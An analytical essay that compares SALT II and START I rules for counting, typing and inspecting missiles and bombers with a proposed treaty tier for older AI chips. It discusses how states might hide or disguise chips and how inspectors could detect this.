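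In October 1972, American intelligence counted 120 launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile fields in Ukraine, for the SS-11, an older missile without separately aimed warheads. A few years later the fields had 180 launchers, all of the type built for the SS-19, so the silos that still held SS-11s looked no different from the rest. Soviet negotiators in Geneva agreed to count every SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launcher but wanted these two fields treated as a special case, according to *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, sent to Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state.

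The final text did not give the Soviet side its exception. It counts all the intercontinental missile launchers in the two areas as multiple-warhead launchers. If 120 of them still held SS-11s in 1979, the Soviet Union used about 9 per cent of its 1,320 places on multiple warheads it had not installed. This was somewhat fair, because it had built the silos alike and could have rebuilt some of them.

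The parties agreed that any launcher they built or substantially altered after the treaty took effect would show from the outside whether it was for multiple-warhead missiles. They exempted construction already under way when they signed.

### Making a difference visible

Bombers were harder to count because one airframe can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a patrol aircraft. SALT II dealt with this by requiring a "functionally related observable difference". An aircraft of a heavy-bomber type was left out of the count only if it had visible features, verifiable by satellite, indicating that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The absence of a bomb bay might have qualified, but a painted stripe would not have. The Soviet Union was using 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers and promised to give them such features within six months of the treaty taking effect.

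Under statements attached to SALT II, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the same test determined whether a converted bomber could be removed from the totals. Each side could also keep up to sixteen aircraft for testing cruise missiles without counting them toward the main limit, provided that most of them were distinguishable in the same way.

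Negotiators relaxed the standard for existing bombers. A B-52 without cruise missiles had to look different from a B-52 with them, but the difference did not have to affect what the aircraft could do. The US Air Force gave the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles rounded fairings where the wing meets the fuselage, mainly so that Soviet satellites could identify those aircraft.

The parties could also rule on a specific item by name. The Tu-142, a Soviet submarine hunter, is closely related to the Tu-95 bomber, but SALT II declared it a different type in its then-current configuration. START I later exempted it too, even though the American commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists calls its design "essentially identical" to the bomber's. Any other aircraft with essentially the Tu-95's design would still count as a former heavy bomber.

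START I allowed on-site inspections, so it could rely on differences that satellites miss. It used the term "distinguishable" for heavy bombers, long-range air-launched cruise missiles, mobile launchers and the canisters that hold missiles. The American commentary on the treaty's definitions, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, explains that distinguishable items always had to have a functional difference. If that difference was hidden inside, the owner had to add an external one. Inspectors had to be able to see the difference on site, but the owner did not have to make it visible from space or park aircraft where satellites would see them.

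Each side chose the features that distinguished its own weapons. Soviet engineers, for example, could decide how inspectors would tell one group of their bombers from another, subject to an implicit duty to choose something meaningful. Each side then demonstrated its features at exhibitions, where the other side's inspectors examined a sample of each kind. A party that found the differences unconvincing could take the matter to the treaty's joint commission. Owners therefore did not have to redesign their weapons to a rival's specification, and inspectors could compare the weapons they saw later with the exhibited samples.

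Milburn and Watman pointed out that an observer outside the aircraft cannot tell a cruise missile with a nuclear warhead from one without. SALT II avoided the problem by counting cruise missiles according to range. If one missile of a type could fly more than 600 kilometres, every missile of that type counted as long-range, unless a shorter-range version had visibly different design features. START I did separate nuclear from conventional missiles, but a long-range conventional missile counted as nuclear unless it was distinguishable from the nuclear ones. This put the burden of proof on the owner, the only party that could remove the doubt.

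### How different a new type has to be

A state that can freely declare new types can avoid the number assigned to an old one. Both treaties therefore listed the changes that made a missile a new type, but with different thresholds.

| Property of the missile | Change that made a new type under SALT II | Change that made a new type under START I |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any | Any |
| Propellant of any stage | Liquid to solid or the reverse | Any change of type |
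| Length | More than 5% | 10% or more, in the missile without its front section or in the first stage |
| Launch weight | More than 5% | 10% or more |
| Diameter | More than 5%, at the widest point | 5% or more, in the first stage |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | 21% or more, and only with a 5% change in the length of the first stage |

SALT II and START I set different thresholds for what counted as a new missile because they created different incentives. SALT II let each side test and deploy only one new type of intercontinental missile, which had to be light. A state that wanted to modernise would claim that its improved missile was still the old type, so negotiators set the threshold low. START I permitted new types but froze the warhead numbers of existing ones, so a state that wanted more warheads on a missile would claim that it was new. The threshold therefore had to be high enough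 that a state could meet it only by making substantial engineering changes.

Under the throw-weight clause, a missile with a higher throw-weight counted as new only if the length of its first stage had also changed. Engineers can raise throw-weight by lightening the upper stages or using better fuel, and an observer might see little of this. Changing the length of the first stage requires a new motor casing, new factory tooling and new flight tests. By requiring this change too, negotiators tied claims of novelty to work that was slow, expensive and visible.

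Arguments continued despite the high thresholds. In 2007 Russia began testing the RS-24, a multiple-warhead missile that closely resembled the single-warhead Topol-M, and called it a new missile. Many outside analysts regarded it as a Topol-M with a different front end. Russia deployed it around the time START I expired in December 2009, so the treaty's commission never had to deal with the consequences.

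These percentages would not work in a treaty on chips. An A100's silicon die measures 826 square millimetres and an H100's measures 814, a difference of about 1.5 per cent. Either treaty's size tests would class them as the same type, although the H100 does more than three times as much arithmetic. Size and weight are a fair guide to a missile's power because they limit the payload it can carry. A chip's capability depends on how many transistors fit on the die and how the designers arrange them, and the H100 has about 80 billion transistors to the A100's 54 billion.

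It would be better to define a chip type by its design. A factory prints each chip from a set of masks, the master patterns for its circuits, and a new set for an advanced chip costs many millions of dollars. Two chips made from the same masks would count as the same type unless the owner could show a functional difference. This rule would separate the A100 from the H100 but group the H100 with the H20 and the H200, a later model with more and faster memory.

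### What an inspector can observe on a chip

The table below lists most of what an inspector in a data hall could check on an open server if the parties no longer trusted any signature from the declared chips. The figures are for the server versions and come from NVIDIA's published specifications or, especially for the H20, from trade reporting.

| Feature | A100 | H100 | H20 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
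| Large dies in the package | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Working memory stacks | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Server socket | SXM4 | SXM5 | SXM5 | SXM6 |
| Rated power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillions of operations a second) | 312 | 989 | 148 | More than 2,000 |

The motherboard is the easiest feature to check. A100 modules do not fit H100 servers, and H100 modules do not fit A100 servers, so an inspector who recognises the motherboard can rule out one of the two chips. This does not work for the versions of both chips built on ordinary plug-in cards, which fit the same slots.

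An inspector can next check the package, which holds the die and the stacks of memory beside it. After removing the heat sink, the inspector can count the stacks. The standard H100 has five working stacks and a blank in the sixth position. Its memory bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes per second, or 0.67 per stack. Six stacks at that rate would provide about 4.0 terabytes per second, the H20's published bandwidth, so the H20 appears to have the same memory as the H100 with one more stack.

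Visual inspection does not show whether a memory stack works. An X-ray image could help, since it shows the outlines of the dies, the connections beneath them and whether a memory stack is real or a blank. It would immediately reveal a B200, but it would not show which circuits on a die the maker has disabled. Owners might object that X-rays can damage memory, so the parties would need to agree on a dose and on who replaces a chip that fails afterwards.

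Markings are weak evidence of a chip's type. NVIDIA prints part numbers on its chips and modules, but a workshop can grind off a number and engrave another, and dealers in counterfeit components routinely do this. The model name that a chip reports to software is only slightly more reliable, because sellers of fake graphics cards have long loaded altered firmware into old cards so that they report a newer model.

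High power draw or speed can rule out a weaker chip, but low readings cannot rule out a stronger one. Any owner can slow a chip down, and an owner who wants a low count under a treaty has reason to do so. A chip that draws 650 watts is not an A100 or an H20, but one that draws 300 watts might be either of these, or an H100 whose owner has capped its power. Speed tests have the same limit. Suppose an inspector disconnects the server from every network, loads a calculation whose answer can be checked, and times it with a separate clock. A result of 900 trillion operations a second proves that the chip is at least as good as an H100, while a result of 148 trillion shows only that the chip did not run faster during the test.

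A treaty inspector worries that a powerful chip is being passed off as a weaker one, which a speed test cannot rule out. Buyers in the chip trade usually have the opposite worry, that a weak chip is being passed off as a more powerful one, and a speed test can settle that.

### Identifying a chip by its timing

Timing can also reveal the layout of a chip. A GPU contains many small processors, and how long each takes to fetch data from a given part of memory depends on the route the data travels across the silicon. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used these delays to identify rented GPUs without a secret key. Their program has one processor at a time follow a chain of memory reads while the others wait, and counts the clock cycles. This produces a table with one delay for each pairing of processor and memory region.

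The table was very steady. In measurements taken about once a minute for six hours on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, under full load, the median variation for a processor was 0.09 cycles on delays of roughly 350 cycles. A classifier then compared this chip with an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation model of the same generation. Using only the pattern of delays, with the overall speed difference removed, it assigned all 358 processors on the two chips to the correct chip.

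The method also revealed features of each chip's design. On a V100, NVIDIA's data-centre chip from 2017, all processors reached memory equally fast. On an H200, the processors fell into two groups of 66, and reading from the other group's side took 31 cycles longer. On a B200, which joins two dies, each group had 74 processors, and crossing between dies took 30 cycles, or 15.5 nanoseconds, longer. Scanning a whole B200 took about two and a half seconds. At that rate, recording a million chips would take about 29 days of total chip time, but a state could finish within an afternoon because each chip can measure itself.

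The evidence for a legacy tier is thinner than these figures suggest. Alpay and Alpay tested five GPUs, none of which was an A100, an H100 or an H20. Their classifier separated two chips that were different products, with 170 and 188 processors, so an inspector could have told them apart by counting. They rely on earlier research by others for the claim that two chips of the same model have different patterns. That claim matters most for the state with 500,000 H100s. Those chips make 125 billion possible pairs, so a fingerprint that works on a handful of chips may produce many accidental matches. A six-hour test under load also reveals little about how the pattern changes over six years of heat and wear.

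The two-way split may be a weak test of type as well, because NVIDIA describes the A100's cache, the fast memory on the die, as also divided into two halves. The A100, H100 and H20 might all show the same broad pattern and differ only in detail, which could be checked only by measuring all three.

A state that controls the machine is the more serious problem. Alpay and Alpay consider a cloud customer who suspects the provider of substituting a cheaper GPU or misreporting its location. They argue that a stand-in elsewhere cannot reproduce the registered chip's pattern. But the pattern is a list of numbers that, unlike a signing key, is not secret from the chip's owner. The owner could measure the chip, store the list, move the chip, and program the stand-in to return the stored values with a little random noise. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a host can refuse to run their method and that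 the method does not prove the integrity of the firmware.

Timing would therefore be most useful to an inspector on site. On the first visit the inspector could load the program, disconnect the network and record each chip's pattern. On a later visit a changed pattern would suggest that someone had replaced a chip. Even then, the chip's own clock counts the cycles and the driver belongs to the owner, so the inspector would want to bring the software and compare the results with a reference chip that the owner has never held.

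### The H20 and its disabled parts

The SS-20, a Soviet intermediate-range missile outside SALT II's limits, raised a problem much like the H20's. Milburn and Watman described it as the first two stages of the SS-16, a three-stage intercontinental missile, and said the two used identical mobile launchers. American critics feared that the Soviet Union might stockpile third stages and turn its SS-20s into intercontinental missiles in a crisis.

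The treaty banned the parts needed to convert an SS-20 into an SS-16. The Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16 during the treaty, and specifically not to produce its third stage, its reentry vehicle or the device for aiming the reentry vehicle. The SS-20s were not counted. Milburn and Watman thought the promise safe because the SS-16 had performed badly in tests, and no military would rely on a conversion that it had hardly ever flown.

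Trade databases and industry analysts identify the H20's silicon as the GH100, the die in the H100, which is why the H20 is commonly viewed as a restricted H100. The arithmetic of its memory stacks is consistent with this. NVIDIA has not published how it limits the H20 to 148 trillion operations per second. It may have disabled parts of the die by blowing fuses (tiny links that a current breaks permanently), set the limit in firmware, or done both.

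Which method NVIDIA used matters a great deal, because people have removed limits that depend on software or firmware before. In 2021 NVIDIA sold the RTX 3060, a graphics card, with a restriction that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ether. The company had described the restriction as a secure link between the driver, the firmware and the chip. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit, and by May 2022 developers of mining software claimed to have defeated it completely on most of the affected cards. A decade earlier, owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 had re-enabled its disabled processors by loading the firmware of a more expensive model.

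These were consumer products, and the limits on export chips may be much stronger. When NVIDIA introduced the A800 in late 2022, a version of the A100 with a slower interconnect for the Chinese market, it said that nobody could program the chip to exceed the export threshold. No one has publicly shown otherwise. But a state that owns 200,000 H20s has far more resources than a miner with a graphics card, and it could gain as much as 170,000 H100-equivalents by unlocking them.

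Forgery weakens a firmware limit further. A Hopper chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has authenticated. If that check relies on an ordinary public-key signature, a quantum computer able to forge the chip's attestation could probably also forge NVIDIA's approval of altered firmware. The limit would then fail at about the same time as the verifier lost the ability to detect the failure. A limit set by a blown fuse would survive because it does not depend on a key.

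The SS-16 precedent applies poorly to a firmware-limited H20 for a related reason. The missile's third stage is a large object made in a factory, whereas the chip's missing part would be a file. Inspectors could not verify a ban on making that file. A laboratory could also test the unlocked chip indoors, unobserved, for as long as it liked.

SALT II's type rule could apply unchanged. Once anyone demonstrated an H20 running at the speed of an H100, every H20 would count as an H100. Like any count based on demonstrated performance, the rule would miss what an owner did in secret. It would also tempt the other side to do the demonstration itself. An American team could unlock an H20, publish the method, and immediately raise the Chinese total by 170,000.

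The sounder default is the one for cruise missiles, under which an H20 counts as an H100 until the owner or the maker shows a lasting functional difference. For the state with a million chips this has a large effect:

| How the 200,000 H20s count | H100-equivalents for the H20s | Fleet total |
|---|---|---|
| At their published arithmetic speed | 29,929 | About 625,000 |
| At a minimum of 40% of an H100 | 80,000 | About 675,000 |
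| As H100s | 200,000 | About 795,000 |

The middle figure suits a case in which inspectors can recognise an H20 but nobody is sure how much of its hidden capacity an owner could recover. The highest figure suits a case in which inspectors cannot tell an H20 from a stronger chip. An increase of 27 per cent is a heavy burden on an honest owner, and a state would be right to complain that it had not designed the ambiguity. The Soviet Union chose how to build the silos at Derazhnya, while the owner of an H20 bought a finished product from an American company and cannot redesign it. START I let the owner choose the distinguishing feature, but that practice is of little use here because the only feature that matters was fixed at the factory.

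A laboratory acceptable to both sides would therefore have to show the difference. If NVIDIA disclosed to both governments how it limits the H20, the laboratory could check the fuses against that description and keep several chips as reference samples, much as START I's exhibitions gave inspectors a reference for comparison. If the limit turned out to be in the silicon, the lower number for the H20 would be justified, provided that inspectors could recognise an H20 when they saw one.

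### Newer chips under older names

An H20 is harder to recognise than an A100. The H200 has the same die and arithmetic speed as the H100, and six working memory stacks. An owner could relabel H200s, cap their power at 400 watts, slow them down and declare them as H20s. Counting stacks would not catch the substitution, and a speed test would measure only the speed the owner had set. If all 200,000 declared H20s were really H200s, the declaration would understate the fleet by about 170,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would have to choose some chips themselves and send them to a laboratory to look for the blown fuses that identify a real H20. This destroys the chips, which limits how many inspectors can examine.

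Substitution is easier to detect for the A100 than for the H20. If all 300,000 declared A100s were H100s, the state would hide about 205,000 H100-equivalents, more than it could with the H20s. But the H100 has a different socket, motherboard and die, so the owner would have to rebuild its servers to look like the older model. An inspector could also remove one chip and have a laboratory measure its features under a microscope, since TSMC made the two dies with different generations of its manufacturing process. A B200 declared as an A100 would hide even more per chip, about seven times the A100's counted capacity, but its two dies and eight memory stacks would be visible once someone lifted the heat sink.

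Disguising a B200 as an A100 would lower the owner's count and also let the chip escape the identity checks that newer chips face, since chips in the legacy tier are exempt. The verifier cannot detect the disguise from a missing attestation, because the owner can switch attestation off on a B200 and a real A100 would not produce one either.

Unrecognised chips should therefore count by default as the strongest type that fits what the inspector has observed. A module in an SXM4 server with one die and five memory stacks counts as an A100, because nothing stronger fits that description. A chip in an SXM5 server with six stacks counts as an H200 unless the reference samples show that it is an H20. A bare die that inspectors are not allowed to examine counts as the strongest chip on the market at the time of the inspection. An owner who wants a lower count can let inspectors examine more of the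 hardware.

SALT II went further, since one launcher with the wrong missile in it changed the count for its whole type. Applied strictly, this rule would count 200,000 H20s as H200s if inspectors found a single H200 among them. That would discourage cheating, but missile crews do not load the wrong missile by accident, while a repair technician might well replace an H20 with a spare H200, since both belong to the same family. A state would be unlikely to accept a rule under which one such mistake could add 170,000 H100-equivalents to its count. A compromise would apply the type rule only to the data hall where the H200 was found, counting every H20 there as an H200 until the owner let inspectors examine them. A technician's mistake would then lead to a few days of inspection, while a state that substituted many chips would still risk having a whole hall counted against its ceiling at the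 higher figure each time an inspector found an H200.

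## A separate ceiling for old items

A treaty could make it harder to pass off newer chips as older ones by counting older chips under a separate ceiling and keeping them at separate sites. START I did something similar for several groups of weapons.

Its main limits applied to deployed weapons, those ready for use. Article IV, in the copy of the *START I Treaty* published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, added smaller ceilings for weapons that each side was testing, using for training, holding in reserve or had disarmed:

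| Group | Ceiling for each side | Permitted places |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers with only non-nuclear weapons, former heavy bombers and training bombers, taken together | 75 | Air bases; training facilities for the training bombers |
| Test bombers | 20 | Flight-test centres and bomber factories |
| Non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers | 250, of which no more than 125 for rail launchers | Listed factories, depots, repair shops, bases and test ranges |
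| Non-deployed mobile launchers | 110, of which no more than 18 on rails | Much the same, plus training facilities |
| Missiles at test ranges | 35, falling to 25 after seven years | Test ranges |

The aircraft in the first two rows did not count toward the ceilings of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Former heavy bombers were reconnaissance, tanker and jamming aircraft that shared a bomber's airframe but carried no weapons for attacking the ground. Only the Soviet Union had any when the two sides signed. Neither side yet had a non-nuclear heavy bomber, so that part of the separate ceiling was for future conversions.

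The small ceiling on test bombers made up for inspectors having no right to visit flight-test centres. If the United States had secretly armed all 20 of its test bombers with the maximum of 20 cruise missiles each, it would have gained 400 warheads, less than 7 per cent of its limit.

Article IV capped the total number of spare missiles for mobile launchers but not for silos. The treaty does not give a reason, but a spare silo missile is of little use without a silo, which satellites can count, while a spare mobile missile needs only a truck. AI chips are more like mobile missiles in this respect.

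The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains how START I treated "retired types", the missiles that a side had withdrawn from service after the treaty took effect. The owner could still launch them, but only from space-launch sites or designated test launchers. It could not build more of them for mobile launchers. Retired silo missiles were exempt from most of the rules on spares, but retired mobile missiles still counted toward the limit of 250 unless the treaty had attributed only one warhead to them.

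### The ten-year rule

Non-nuclear bombers were the group most open to abuse, since they were working bombers in regular service. Soviet negotiators feared that the United States would declare its newest bomber, the stealthy B-2, non-nuclear to exempt it from the main limits. In 1990 the United States was planning to buy 75 B-2s, the same number that the side ceiling allowed. Each could carry 16 weapons, so together they could have carried 1,200, a fifth of the warhead limit, without counting toward it.

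The negotiators settled this by creating a category called the "non-modern heavy bomber". A bomber was non-modern if the first aircraft of its type had been stationed at an air base more than ten years earlier, and only non-modern bombers could move to the non-nuclear group. In September 1990 American negotiators stated formally that a newer bomber deployed with only non-nuclear weapons would count as an ordinary nuclear bomber without cruise missiles, which meant one bomber and one warhead against the main limits. Former heavy bombers did not have to be old, presumably because they carried no weapons for attacking the ground.

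The test applied to the age of the type, so an individual aircraft could be much younger. The type had to be ten years old on the day the question arose, not on the day of signature. The first B-2 reached its base in December 1993, so every B-2 became non-modern in December 2003, including those delivered years after the first. The Soviet Union had won a ten-year delay, which was probably enough, because by then the B-2 was no longer a new and unfamiliar threat.

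### The bombers at Davis-Monthan

The United States also had very old B-52C, B-52D, B-52E and B-52F bombers in long-term storage at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona. They were generally unsafe to inspect, and many aircraft at the base had no landing gear or hydraulics, so nobody could open their bomb bays.

START I covered the bombers stored at Davis-Monthan in a separate agreed statement. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the American commentary, the United States did not have to exhibit these aircraft or supply photographs and technical data on them. In return, it could keep them only at Davis-Monthan, and none could leave until it had been eliminated under the treaty's procedures. Soviet inspectors could count the aircraft and look at them as they found them, but do nothing more. They had one initial inspection, and could return whenever more than five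 bombers had been at the base for over a week and dismantling had not begun. Those visits counted toward the normal limit of 15 such inspections a year. The Soviet Union would have had the same arrangement if it had set up a similar storage base.

These bombers did not get a separate ceiling. The treaty defined every heavy bomber as deployed unless it was a test, training or non-nuclear bomber, and bombers counted toward the limits until their owner eliminated or converted them. A B-52D with no landing gear therefore still counted as one bomber and one warhead. Davis-Monthan is a precedent for how inspectors might treat old chips, but the limit of 75 disarmed and training aircraft is a better precedent for a separate ceiling.

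A verifier who cannot trust a signature from an A100, like an inspector facing a B-52 with a jammed bomb bay, can learn little about the individual item. Both can still count the items and insist that they stay where they are. Confinement is harder to enforce for chips, because a technician can carry an A100 out in a bag and plug it in elsewhere, while a bomber without landing gear cannot take off. Confining chips would therefore depend on the cameras and seals that inspectors left behind.

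### Keeping the groups apart

START I also restricted where each side could base its bombers. Bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, those with other nuclear weapons and those with only non-nuclear weapons had to have separate bases. Neither side could keep nuclear cruise missiles at bases for the other two kinds, and storage areas for any bomber's nuclear weapons had to be at least 100 kilometres from non-nuclear bomber bases and training facilities. Former heavy bombers could share a base with armed ones.

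Inspectors could easily check compliance with these rules. A cruise-missile bomber based at a non-nuclear base was a violation, and nobody had to prove what the aircraft was for. Because of the distances, a state wanting to rearm its non-nuclear bombers would also have had to move nuclear weapons a long way first, which the other side might have noticed.

A few existing sites broke the distance rules, and the negotiators let them stay. Two Soviet missile depots, at Khrizolitovyy and Surovatikha, could remain as close as 20 kilometres to an area where mobile missiles operated, instead of the usual 100. A training site at Plesetsk could stay near a test range with no more than 12 launchers. Each exception would end if the site closed, because the Soviet Union could not reopen it.

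### Clauses for a legacy tier

A legacy tier could borrow from all of these arrangements, though no treaty has applied them to chips.

The entry clause could depend on when a chip was made or on what kind of key it has. A date rule copied from START I would work badly. It would treat an H100 made in 2026 as dating from 2022, when the type first shipped, and if eligibility depended on a type's current age, every B200 would eventually qualify. A fixed cut-off date for individual chips would avoid these problems, but the usual evidence for a chip's date is a code printed on it, which a workshop can change.

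The key algorithm is a better test, because the tier exists for chips that have no key or a forgeable one, and a laboratory could check the algorithm once for each chip type. But if this were the only test, the tier would stay open for as long as anyone made chips with elliptic-curve keys, and states would have a reason to keep buying them.

Combining the two criteria would be better. A chip would enter the tier if its type had no quantum-resistant key and its owner had registered it by a fixed closing date. Nobody would then have to prove when a chip was made, because an owner cannot present a chip for inspection before it exists.

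START I had a similar closed list for "former types", missiles that had left service before the treaty took effect. It listed only the Minuteman I and Polaris A-3, which the United States could fly with reentry vehicles for research without creating a new type. The Soviet SS-9 and the American Titan II also met the definition, but the parties left them off because they planned to use them only for space launches. If either had flown with a reentry vehicle, it would have counted as a new type, with a new warhead number. An A100 that turned up after the closing date should likewise fall under the rules for modern chips. It could not meet them, so its owner would have to destroy it.

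*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that could serve as a model for the register. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty is meant for a coalition led by the United States and China, and would stop the development of AI far more capable than people. It gives each state 120 days to list its clusters of AI chips by location, type, quantity, serial number and interconnect, and requires an update every 90 days. A legacy register could use the same entries and add the public keys of the H100s and H20s.

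The tier's ceiling could be inside the main limit or separate from it, and START I used both arrangements. It had sublimits of 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles and 1,540 on heavy missiles, such as the SS-18, and both counted toward the main limit of 6,000. Non-nuclear bombers had a ceiling separate from the main limits because their owner had disarmed them. An A100 placed in the tier can still do as much arithmetic as before, so the tier belongs inside the main limit.

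Counting old chips within the main limit also gives the owner a reason to retire them. Suppose the state with a million chips has a main limit of one million H100-equivalents. Its old chips count as 625,000, which leaves room for 375,000 H100-equivalents of newer ones. If it scrapped its A100s, it could buy about 95,000 H100-equivalents of chips that a verifier can check. If old chips had a separate ceiling beside the main limit, scrapping the A100s would free no room for newer chips, and the state would probably run them until they failed.

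The sites clause would require the owner to name every hall that holds legacy chips. A useful test from Scher and colleagues is that inspectors should be able to reach each site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Their draft also forbids spreading chips over so many places that nobody can monitor them all. Halls could be for either work or storage. In working halls, inspectors could open servers and compare chips with reference samples. In storage halls, modeled on Davis-Monthan, they would count sealed and unpowered chips as they found them, and no chip could leave except for destruction. An owner that did not want to run its A100s but was not ready to give them up could store them there and avoid most of the intrusion.

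Finally, an owner would not be allowed to put legacy chips and newer chips in the same cluster. If a verifier relies on signatures from B300s or their successors to confirm what a cluster is doing, a few hundred A100s on the same network could do work that no signature covers. Separate halls also help against newer chips disguised as legacy ones, because any newer chip in a legacy hall would be a violation, whatever it was running and however it was labeled, just as a cruise-missile bomber stationed at the wrong base was a violation.

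Distance would be a much weaker safeguard for chips than it was for bombers, because data travels 100 kilometres through fibre in about half a millisecond. The parties should instead limit the data rate between a legacy hall and any newer one. Scher and colleagues treat chips in different machines as one cluster if the machines can exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, and the same threshold could serve as the limit. An H100's links to its neighbours inside a server carry 288 times as much.

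### Three ways to set the ceiling

The simplest ceiling is the stock that the owner declares at the start. START I used one for the Tu-95RTs, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft built on the airframe of the Tu-95 bomber. The Soviet Union declared 37, which did not count as former heavy bombers, but any built later would have counted toward the limit of 75. Because this kind of ceiling requires no cuts, the owner has little reason to hide chips but does have a reason to declare too many. A state with 250,000 A100s that declares 300,000 could later add 50,000 smuggled chips without exceeding the ceiling. Inspectors would have to count the whole stock before the declared number became the ceiling.

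The same gap opens by itself as chips wear out. If 5 per cent of the fleet failed each year, after four years the real stock would be about 116,000 H100-equivalents below a fixed ceiling. The treaty could close the gap by lowering the ceiling whenever a chip left the register, so that no other chip could take its place.

A ceiling below the declared stock forces immediate cuts. START I let the Soviet Union keep only 154 of its 308 SS-18 launchers. For the hypothetical state, a ceiling of 500,000 H100-equivalents would mean cutting about 125,000, which it could do by scrapping every A100 and H20 and keeping every H100. Inspectors would then have half as many chips to watch, and the state would have lost only a fifth of its computing capacity. But it would have to destroy half a million working chips, and because it would know this before it filled in the register, it would be tempted to leave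 some out. The Soviet Union had much less room to do this with the SS-18, because the United States had been counting the silos by satellite for years.

If the ceiling falls over time, the owner loses nothing by making the first declaration, and the cuts come later. START I lowered several side ceilings after seven years, including the one on missiles at test ranges. Scher and colleagues write that AI chips typically have a working life of only a few years, so a slow schedule would mostly remove chips that their owners were about to replace. An owner that expects cuts still has some reason to hide chips at the start, but less if the main limit lets it replace each chip it removes with a newer one.

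The falling ceiling is the best of the three options, provided it starts at the number of chips inspectors have counted and drops whenever a chip leaves the register.

### Switching the chips off

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no separate tier for older chips. Under Article VII, which covers chips of any age, a technical body decides whether the available methods can show what a group of chips is doing. If it decides they cannot, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or some other approved method must continually confirm that they stay off. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have weaknesses that would let owners get around remote monitoring, so their draft relies on inspectors in the data halls, with shutdown as the fallback. The United States and China could each veto the body's decisions.

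There is a good case for this. A hall that uses no power is easier to check than one running approved work, and nobody needs to know whether the chips inside are A100s or disguised B200s. Software improvements do not matter either. If the hypothetical fleet ran at full load, its heat would be hard to hide from satellites.

The owner would lose the use of expensive hardware, however. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the state's 500,000 H100s would have cost around $16 billion. A state that expected to have to switch them off would have a strong reason not to declare them. The rule also reduces the need for inspectors' access less than it seems to, because the draft still calls for someone to keep confirming that the chips are off, and inspectors who can do that could also monitor chips in use.

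It also does little about breakout. A state that expelled the inspectors could have its chips running again within days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips would lengthen the warning time. They decided against it because they think states can track chips and check their use well enough, and because the chips are useful for running existing AI models.

Switching off makes more sense as the penalty when inspectors lose access. Inspections can lapse while limits stay in force, as they did under New START, so a legacy tier could require its halls to shut down if inspectors could not visit for, say, 60 days. Satellites could then roughly check compliance from outside, which they could not do for a hall that was expected to be running.

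### Leaving small clusters alone

The same draft lets a group of chips stay outside the monitored sites unless it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing speed or memory. Sixteen H100s would need at least about two years to complete a training run of the size that the draft prohibits, and few private individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues also think a lower limit would be hard to enforce. They expect governments to find a site with 100,000 chips easily and one with 10,000 probably without much trouble, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They would consider lowering the limit to 8 H100s if necessary.

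The memory test matters a great deal for old chips, which tend to have a lot of memory for their speed:

| Chip | Most allowed by speed alone | Most allowed by speed and memory |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 gigabytes) | 50 | 16 |
| H100 (80 gigabytes) | 16 | 16 |
| H20 (96 gigabytes) | 106 | 13 |

Under a speed test alone, anyone could run 106 H20s unmonitored, and together they would have as much memory as about 127 H100s. Adding a memory test lowers the limit to 13 H20s.

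A legacy tier should include an exemption like this because many A100s are in universities and small companies or on the second-hand market, and a register of every one could never be completed. The exemption cannot replace the tier because an owner could use it to avoid monitoring by splitting up a fleet, although the hypothetical fleet would have to be split into about 65,000 separate clusters. The draft forbids owners to break up or rotate their chips to avoid monitoring, but enforcing that rule depends on someone noticing, and a cluster of 16 chips uses less power than some shops.

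### Fitting new hardware

Retrofitting is the most attractive alternative because it would let the owner use its chips while giving the verifier a signature it could trust. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take under two years, but only for one version of the hardware. Scher and colleagues are more cautious about the timing. They rely on a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, in which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that good on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. That estimate assumes the opponent is a capable state that would face serious consequences if caught. The three also thought less secure versions might be ready within months.

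More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still estimated that developing the technology would take two to five years. Once it exists, they hope that owners could fit it to existing chips in another one to two years. Together, the estimates give three to seven years from the start of serious work.

None of these estimates comes from an actual retrofit, and the work could easily take longer than the engineers expect. To finish its 125,000 servers in two years, the hypothetical state would have to retrofit about 250 every working day, each with an inspector present. Some of the A100s would be scrapped before they could be retrofitted. Most of the benefit would come from the H100s, which provide 80 per cent of the fleet's computing power.

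Retrofitting also requires a register, because an inspector cannot confirm that every H100 has its new hardware without a list of H100s. Scher and colleagues' estimate of one to two years assumes that governments are already tracking the chips. A state could therefore declare its old chips now, run them under the tier's rules and move them out of the tier as the hardware became available. The scheduled cuts in the ceiling should start no earlier than the fourth year, and the parties' joint commission should be able to postpone them if the hardware is late. Otherwise the owner would have to scrap chips that it could have made verifiable a year or two later.

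## When an item starts counting, when it stops, and against whose total

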